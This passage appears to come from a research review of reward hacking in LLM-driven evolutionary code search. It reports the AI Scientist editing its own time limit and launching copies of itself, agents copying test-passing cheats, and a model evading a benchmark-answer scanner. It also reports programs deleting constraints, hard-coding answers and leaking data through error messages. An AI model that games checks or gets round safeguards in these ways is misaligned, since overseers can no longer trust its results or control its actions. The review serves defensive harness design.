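The best-known early case, from 2024, involves the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose research ideas, run experiments on them and write papers. It was not searching for high-scoring programs. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues, whose group includes two of the developers, add that in one case it changed the limit from two hours to four.

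The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit, made after an experiment had exceeded it, was an attempt at manipulation. Neither account establishes that the longer limit took effect, and the edit earned no score. A person whose job ran out of time might also raise the limit, unless someone had told them it was fixed. Still, The AI Scientist changed the limit directly, whereas GenProg's sleeping programs got around a cap on processor time without containing any reference to it.

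In another run, the system wrote an experiment that launched a new copy of itself. According to the 2024 paper, the copies multiplied until someone had to step in, but the developers later wrote that the script called itself endlessly and crashed. A third experiment saved its progress after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. This side effect would have been interference only if it had left too little space for other experiments.

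The developers' accounts also differ on sandboxing. In 2024 they wrote that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", but they later referred to "a controlled sandbox". The earlier description fits the runaway processes better.

### Does seeing a cheat lead a model to cheat?

An exploit can spread through selection alone, because programs that use it score higher and so have more offspring. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating can also spread when one model sees another do it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a language model with tools for editing and testing code.

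Each agent in these experiments received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a sorting test might give the input 3 1 2 and expect 1 3 2, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write special cases for them, and asked them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass, such as by writing code that returned 1 3 2 for that one input. Agents in teams could also open a shared file of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the harness had accepted each submission.

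The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest code | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

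When the harness assigned the labels automatically, most agents copied a cheat even if it was marked as rejected. Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, since many agents cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Any cheat in the record also shows a method that works, which would explain why agents copied rejected ones. The experiments support both explanations. One sentence telling agents that the harness accepted code passing the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, with no example to copy. When Vaid removed the labels from a record containing a cheat, 74 of 84 agents still copied it.

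Cheating rates differed widely between models. Without a cheat to look at, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. When they could see one accepted cheat, the shares were 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

These were teams of agents, not evolutionary searches. They are most alike in that both show a model earlier programs along with evidence that an automatic check approved them. A high score in an archive could work much like the "accepted" label. It is therefore plausible that a language model in an evolutionary search would copy an exploit from its prompt, but the rates may be quite different.

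One reason is that the faulty test left no honest way to pass. In most searches, a model can raise the score by improving the program, so it has less need to cheat. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule against cheating, while the model in the cache study had no such rule for the locked code.

The way a prompt presents a cheat also affects how often agents use it. In one experiment, agents working alone saw a working cheat as a piece of code with no author. Only 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 that saw no cheat. Attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no difference in that experiment. In another, agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often (48 of 84) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). The code in an archive is also written by models, but prompts usually present it as examples rather than as the work of teammates.

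Of these results, the one for rejected cheats applies least well to evolutionary search, because a search normally shows the model its best programs, and a cheat the evaluator has rejected would seldom reach the prompt. It matters for systems that also show failed attempts, or that keep a program in the archive after someone has identified it as a cheat.

Vaid's teams also lacked selection. To cheat, an agent had to write the cheating code, whereas in an evolutionary search the model often edits a parent that already contains the exploit. The exploit then survives unless the edit removes it. An exploit could therefore spread more easily within a lineage than in Vaid's teams, even with a model that rarely copies cheats.

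Exploits seem less likely to spread to new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Many evolutionary searches start a new prompt for each candidate, so an exploit would have to spread through the archive rather than through the model's memory of an earlier problem. An experiment could measure spread through the archive by letting an exploit appear among the examples in the prompt but never become a parent.

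## Which of the older lessons did LLM-driven search keep, relearn or lack?

LLM-driven search kept time limits and, in several systems, some kind of sandbox. Its developers had to relearn that a candidate should not be able to change the code that scores it. Most of them seem not to run a few useless programs through the harness before the search begins, though this takes the least effort of the older practices.

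### The older practices, one at a time

Time limits are still common. *CORAL* (2026) describes a search by cooperating agents that runs each evaluation in a child process and stops it after 300 seconds by default. It records a timeout with its own status and no score, which distinguishes slow programs from wrong ones.

The question of how to score a timed-out program has also returned. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third search system, GEPA, on ten problems from computer systems research. In an OpenEvolve run, one program for reordering database tables hit a 600-second limit. A harness that discarded timed-out programs would have lost it, but the researchers had added an automatic retry, which turned it into a program that took 2.6 seconds and became the best of the run.

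Isolation varies more. FunSearch had a sandbox for untrusted code, but its public code omits it, so anyone who adapts that code has to supply one. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that evolves scaffolds, the code that prompts a language model and gives it tools. Each evaluation runs in a container, a lightweight isolated environment with its own files. The container limits processor use, memory and elapsed time, and it has no network access, which would have prevented GenProg's candidates from sending their emails.

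Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, gives each agent a separate working copy of the project. This stops parallel agents from overwriting each other's files, but each copy includes the evaluation code, so the separation does not protect the score from the agent.

Other systems from 2026 do keep the scorer out of reach. *CORAL* stores its grading code in a private folder that the agents can't read or change. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared how well nine language models improve a scaffold, kept the scorers outside the sandbox.

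LLM-driven search has no clear equivalent of Weimer's advice to test the harness with an empty program, an endless loop and a program that always crashes. Vesper's developers describe no such check. Huang and colleagues score the starting scaffold before the search, but like GenProg's sanity check, this tests the harness only on a program that works. The equivalent of an empty program depends on the task. For the cache policies that were supposed to discard 88% of their tokens, it is a policy that discards nothing. Running that policy once before the search would have produced a nearly perfect score and shown that the harness didn't check how many tokens were discarded.

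Researchers do vary the inputs, mostly to prevent overfitting. In one task, Cheng and colleagues scored candidates on 30% of the data during the search and used the full set for the final result, much as GenProg sampled its tests. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used the public tests from programming contests during the search, then tested the best programs on the private ones.

They also rechecked their best result on circle packing, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The search's scorer tolerated errors of up to one millionth. To pass AlphaEvolve's exact checker, the winning arrangement needed each radius reduced by a hundred-millionth, which changed the sum only in the seventh decimal place.

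Rescoring helps only if the second scorer differs from the first in whatever made the score misleading. Rerunning the programs did not expose the false network prices that Oved and colleagues found. But rerunning does reveal the effect of luck on scores. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, three evaluations of the same scaffold differed by up to 2.2 points out of 100.

The table summarises the evidence. "Not checked" leaves open whether a system has the safeguard.

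| Practice | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Systems from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits | Not checked | 600 seconds in one task (Cheng and colleagues) | Not checked | 300 seconds by default (*CORAL*) |
| Process or container isolation | FunSearch: sandbox, absent from the public code. AlphaEvolve: not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Container without a network (*Harmony Harness*) |
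| Restricted language or editing | AlphaEvolve: markers around the editable code; enforcement not checked | Markers, but limited edits can ignore them (Poudel and colleagues) | Enforced markers (Lange and colleagues) | Model can write only to the scaffold and a scratch area (Huang and colleagues) |
| Verdict out of reach | FunSearch: not always, since one program overwrote an answer in memory. AlphaEvolve: not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Scorer outside the sandbox (Huang and colleagues) |
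| Trial with useless programs | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None described for Vesper |
| Varied or unseen inputs | Not checked | Depends on the task | Private contest tests (Lange and colleagues) | 448 unseen tasks (Huang and colleagues) |
| Rescoring of winners | Not checked | Not checked | Exact checker for circle packing (Lange and colleagues) | Second model reads the code (Vesper) |

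### Limiting what the model may edit

Genetic programming often protected the host by using a language in which a program could do little harm. Language models write ordinary Python or C++, so LLM-driven search usually limits which parts of the program can change instead. This protection is weaker because new code in the editable part can still open files or start processes. The closest precedent for limiting edits is Nordin's machine-code system, in which mutation and crossover could not touch the header, the footer or the return instruction around the evolved code.

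ShinkaEvolve enforces its limits in a similar way. The model replaces a passage, rewrites the whole file or combines two programs. If the result changes anything outside the code marked as editable, the system rejects it and prompts the model to try again, with feedback on what was wrong.

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when models rewrote whole files than when they made limited edits. One of their two examples comes from a task called Prism, which places language models on graphics processors as cheaply as possible. One rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Looking up the limit then raised an error, but the program caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. Similarly, GenProg's PHP harness counted a crash as a pass.

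The other example is the data-transfer task that Oved and colleagues also used. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses a route. A whole-file rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

A third exploit in the same paper does not depend on either kind of edit. Some language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The task was to spread the experts' work evenly over several processors, and one program achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The fitness function was misspecified, and the researchers corrected it by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

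The size of the edit may not explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues argue that a limited edit could not have deleted the memory limit, because the limit could be placed outside the markers. But Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve applies limited edits anywhere in the file, and they lost locked code that way. In the circle-packing experiment, ShinkaEvolve asked for whole-file rewrites 45% of the time and still protected the locked code. Enforcing the lock therefore probably matters more than limiting the size of the edit. Small edits may still help, since a model that changes five lines is less likely to drop a constraint by accident than one that retypes five hundred.

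Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing whole-file rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before allowing them, the researcher should remove from the file any code that the search doesn't need to change. Doing so would have helped in the Prism case even without enforced markers, because a model can't delete a memory limit in a file it isn't given.

They also recommend showing the model only the functions it needs, which resembles choosing the building blocks for a genetic programming run. They recommend this to focus the search, not to make it safe. Leaving a function out of the prompt doesn't stop the model from calling it.

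*Harmony Harness* describes another way to protect scoring code. The system copies the scoring files before each edit and restores them afterwards, so the model's changes to them never affect the evaluation. This prevents interference only from changes made during editing. GenProg's candidate deleted the expected answers while it was running, and preventing that requires a sandbox or a fresh copy of the files for every test.

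### Injecting the settings and moving the scorer

Sometimes the model needs to edit almost the whole program. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) builds a test around a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Each candidate is a whole training script, and the script that reaches a required level of prediction error soonest wins. A script could cheat by testing itself on easier text or by redefining the error to be always low.

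Jin and colleagues let the LLM edit any line of the script, but their harness overrides the critical settings when the script runs. It replaces the training data, the test data, the length of the test passages and the function for calculating the error with its own. It also protects the masks that control which parts of the text the model being trained can use for each prediction.

This doesn't depend on markers or on the model's cooperation, and the search still beat the previous record. After about 900 programs, the best script finished in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the earlier record. However, a script can no longer win by using a better error function, even a legitimate one. Injection also protects only what the researchers listed. Preventing a script from altering the timer, for example, would require a separate defence.

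Huang and colleagues instead separated the scorer from the candidate. Each evaluation takes place in five steps:

1. The model edits the scaffold in its own sandbox, where it can read the results of earlier evaluations.
2. The harness makes a read-only copy of the scaffold.
3. A second sandbox receives that copy and the task, with the expected answer and scoring details removed.
4. The scaffold works on the task in an empty workspace.
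5. The scorer, which stays on the host, compares the result with the expected answer.

This is the safer of the two designs for the sorting harness, in which the comparison happens outside the enclosure. But unlike in genetic programming, the model that edits the scaffold can see the expected answers to the 160 practice tasks, which it needs to work out what went wrong, so it could write them into the scaffold. Huang and colleagues guard against this with the 448 other tasks, which they use only after freezing the final scaffold.

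*Harmony Harness* shows why the unseen tasks matter. In one search for scaffolds that write secure code, a variant scored perfectly on the 30 tasks used in the search, compared with 46.7 for the original scaffold. The paper presents this as a failure and measures security on other tasks. When Harmony Harness's developers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for comparison, it repeatedly produced scaffolds that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks.

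### A second model that reads the code

Vesper adds a separate agent that reads each candidate's code after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents. The developers tested this on the same circle-packing task, with two runs for each setting and a budget of 40 million tokens per run. In some settings, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

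| Model writing the programs | Could search earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The developers conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The difference between these two models is large, but the evidence covers only this pair and one task. The inspector was always the weaker model, and nobody measured its error rate, so it may have missed exploits or flagged legitimate programs. It found no exploits in the weaker model's programs, and this result has some independent support, because that model's runs without inspection produced no impossibly high scores.

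The paper also states that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but its figures show one tie and one loss. Inspection used part of the budget, so the stronger model tried about a quarter fewer programs.

Without inspection, the stronger model's top recorded score was above ten billion, though the true sum of the radii can't exceed about 2.88. The circles don't overlap, so their total area is at most 1, the area of the square. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are equal, which gives a limit of √(26/π). The developers later discarded scores above 3 from the uninspected runs, and the best remaining scores were at least as good as those from the inspected runs.

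A threshold of 3 would miss an exploit that scored 2.7. But a program outside the agent's reach could check every circle's position and size exactly, as AlphaEvolve's checker does. Oved and colleagues found no exploits in circle packing when the scorer checked the output, though they used different models and looked only at the best program from each run. Still, a second model should add little to a well-protected scorer in circle packing. Inspection should be more useful where no simple calculation can show whether a program did the job.

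*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* goes too far in claiming that no existing framework could detect exploits of this kind. In 2025 ShinkaEvolve already rejected edits to locked code and, as Cheng and colleagues note, bred only from programs that passed a correctness check. Jin and colleagues' harness also overrode manipulated settings before Vesper. These measures mostly prevent exploits or reject bad outputs, so Vesper may still have been the first to have a second model inspect the code of scored programs. None of the earlier frameworks compared here did so, but they are only a few of those in use.

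Other projects have since used models as inspectors. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to do machine-learning tasks. Early versions sometimes shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it. A second model now reads the code before it runs, and if that model finds an exploit, the harness skips the run and gives a reward of −0.5. Reading the code first also prevents side effects, which Vesper's inspection after scoring can't do.

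### How the lessons travelled

The developers of LLM-driven search kept methods from earlier evolutionary search and credited the earlier work. In ShinkaEvolve, for example, Lange and colleagues divide programs among separate "islands" that occasionally exchange members, and they cite work on this idea from 1989. They also cite the anecdote collection by Lehman and colleagues, but for the way evolution links related solutions across generations, not as a warning about exploits.

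Vesper's developers take the idea of exploits from 2016 and 2022 work on AI safety and reinforcement learning. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues cite the genetic programming literature on interference. Cheng and colleagues call the problem "reward hacking", the usual term in reinforcement learning. They compare a limit on changed lines to a penalty used in that field to keep a new policy close to the old one.

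A more direct link is that some of the same people worked on both. Joel Lehman, lead author of the anecdote collection, also led *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), an early paper on using language models to make the changes in an evolutionary search. ShinkaEvolve's developers cite that paper as a source for their crossover method. Jeff Clune, another author of the collection, later worked on both the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

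Knowing the earlier stories of programs that interfered with their own evaluation did not guarantee that developers would build a safe harness. The AI Scientist ran with little sandboxing, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers left the markers that their detector relied on in code that the agents could rewrite.

Researchers may have learned more from experience within their own group. Alexander Novikov, who described FunSearch's exploits, co-wrote its paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), and was then lead author on AlphaEvolve's. Robert Lange led the report on Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, whose kernels got past their correctness check in February 2025. Seven months later he and his colleagues published ShinkaEvolve, with enforced markers and an exact recheck of its best packing. The timing is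 consistent with researchers learning from earlier failures, but doesn't prove that they did.

### Are the older rules enough?

One view is that ordinary engineering would be enough if people applied it. Most of the exploits with a known mechanism support this. Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator to check that a cache policy kept the right number of tokens, and equally simple checks deal with the unused experts and the false network prices. These checks work the same way whether a language model or a random mutation produced the program.

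An audit in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) adds some evidence that models don't take every chance to interfere with their evaluation. It covered 90 reported runs of a search for problem-solving rules, along with 13 earlier attempts. In the reported runs, 131 evaluations failed, and 120 of the resulting error messages revealed where the evaluator was stored. No program or analysis script used that location, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the evaluator file.

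The opposing view is that a model that understands its harness calls for defences that genetic programming never needed. For example, in one run from the same audit, the model first tested whether it would be shown the text of an error message. It then wrote a program that tried about 150 rules on made-up data and deliberately failed with an error message that listed the rankings. In another run, a program used an error message to report its own internal counters.

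Neither program returned hidden test data or gained a false score, so these were not exploits, but the same route could have carried hidden data. A mutation operator in genetic programming doesn't read error messages, so a harness that was safe for GenProg could leak information to a language model. The old remedy of closing the channel still applies, and the system's developers later restricted the feedback.

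Huang and colleagues report a case that is harder to handle with the older rules. Their scaffolds could search the web, so a scanner checked the search results for known benchmark answers. They also had a second model read the full record of every run for attempts to get around the scanner. They found such attempts in runs with one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, and set the affected scores to zero. Avida's organisms also evolved to pass a test that should have removed them, but only through selection over many generations. A language model can try to get around a safeguard within a single run, before selection has had any effect.
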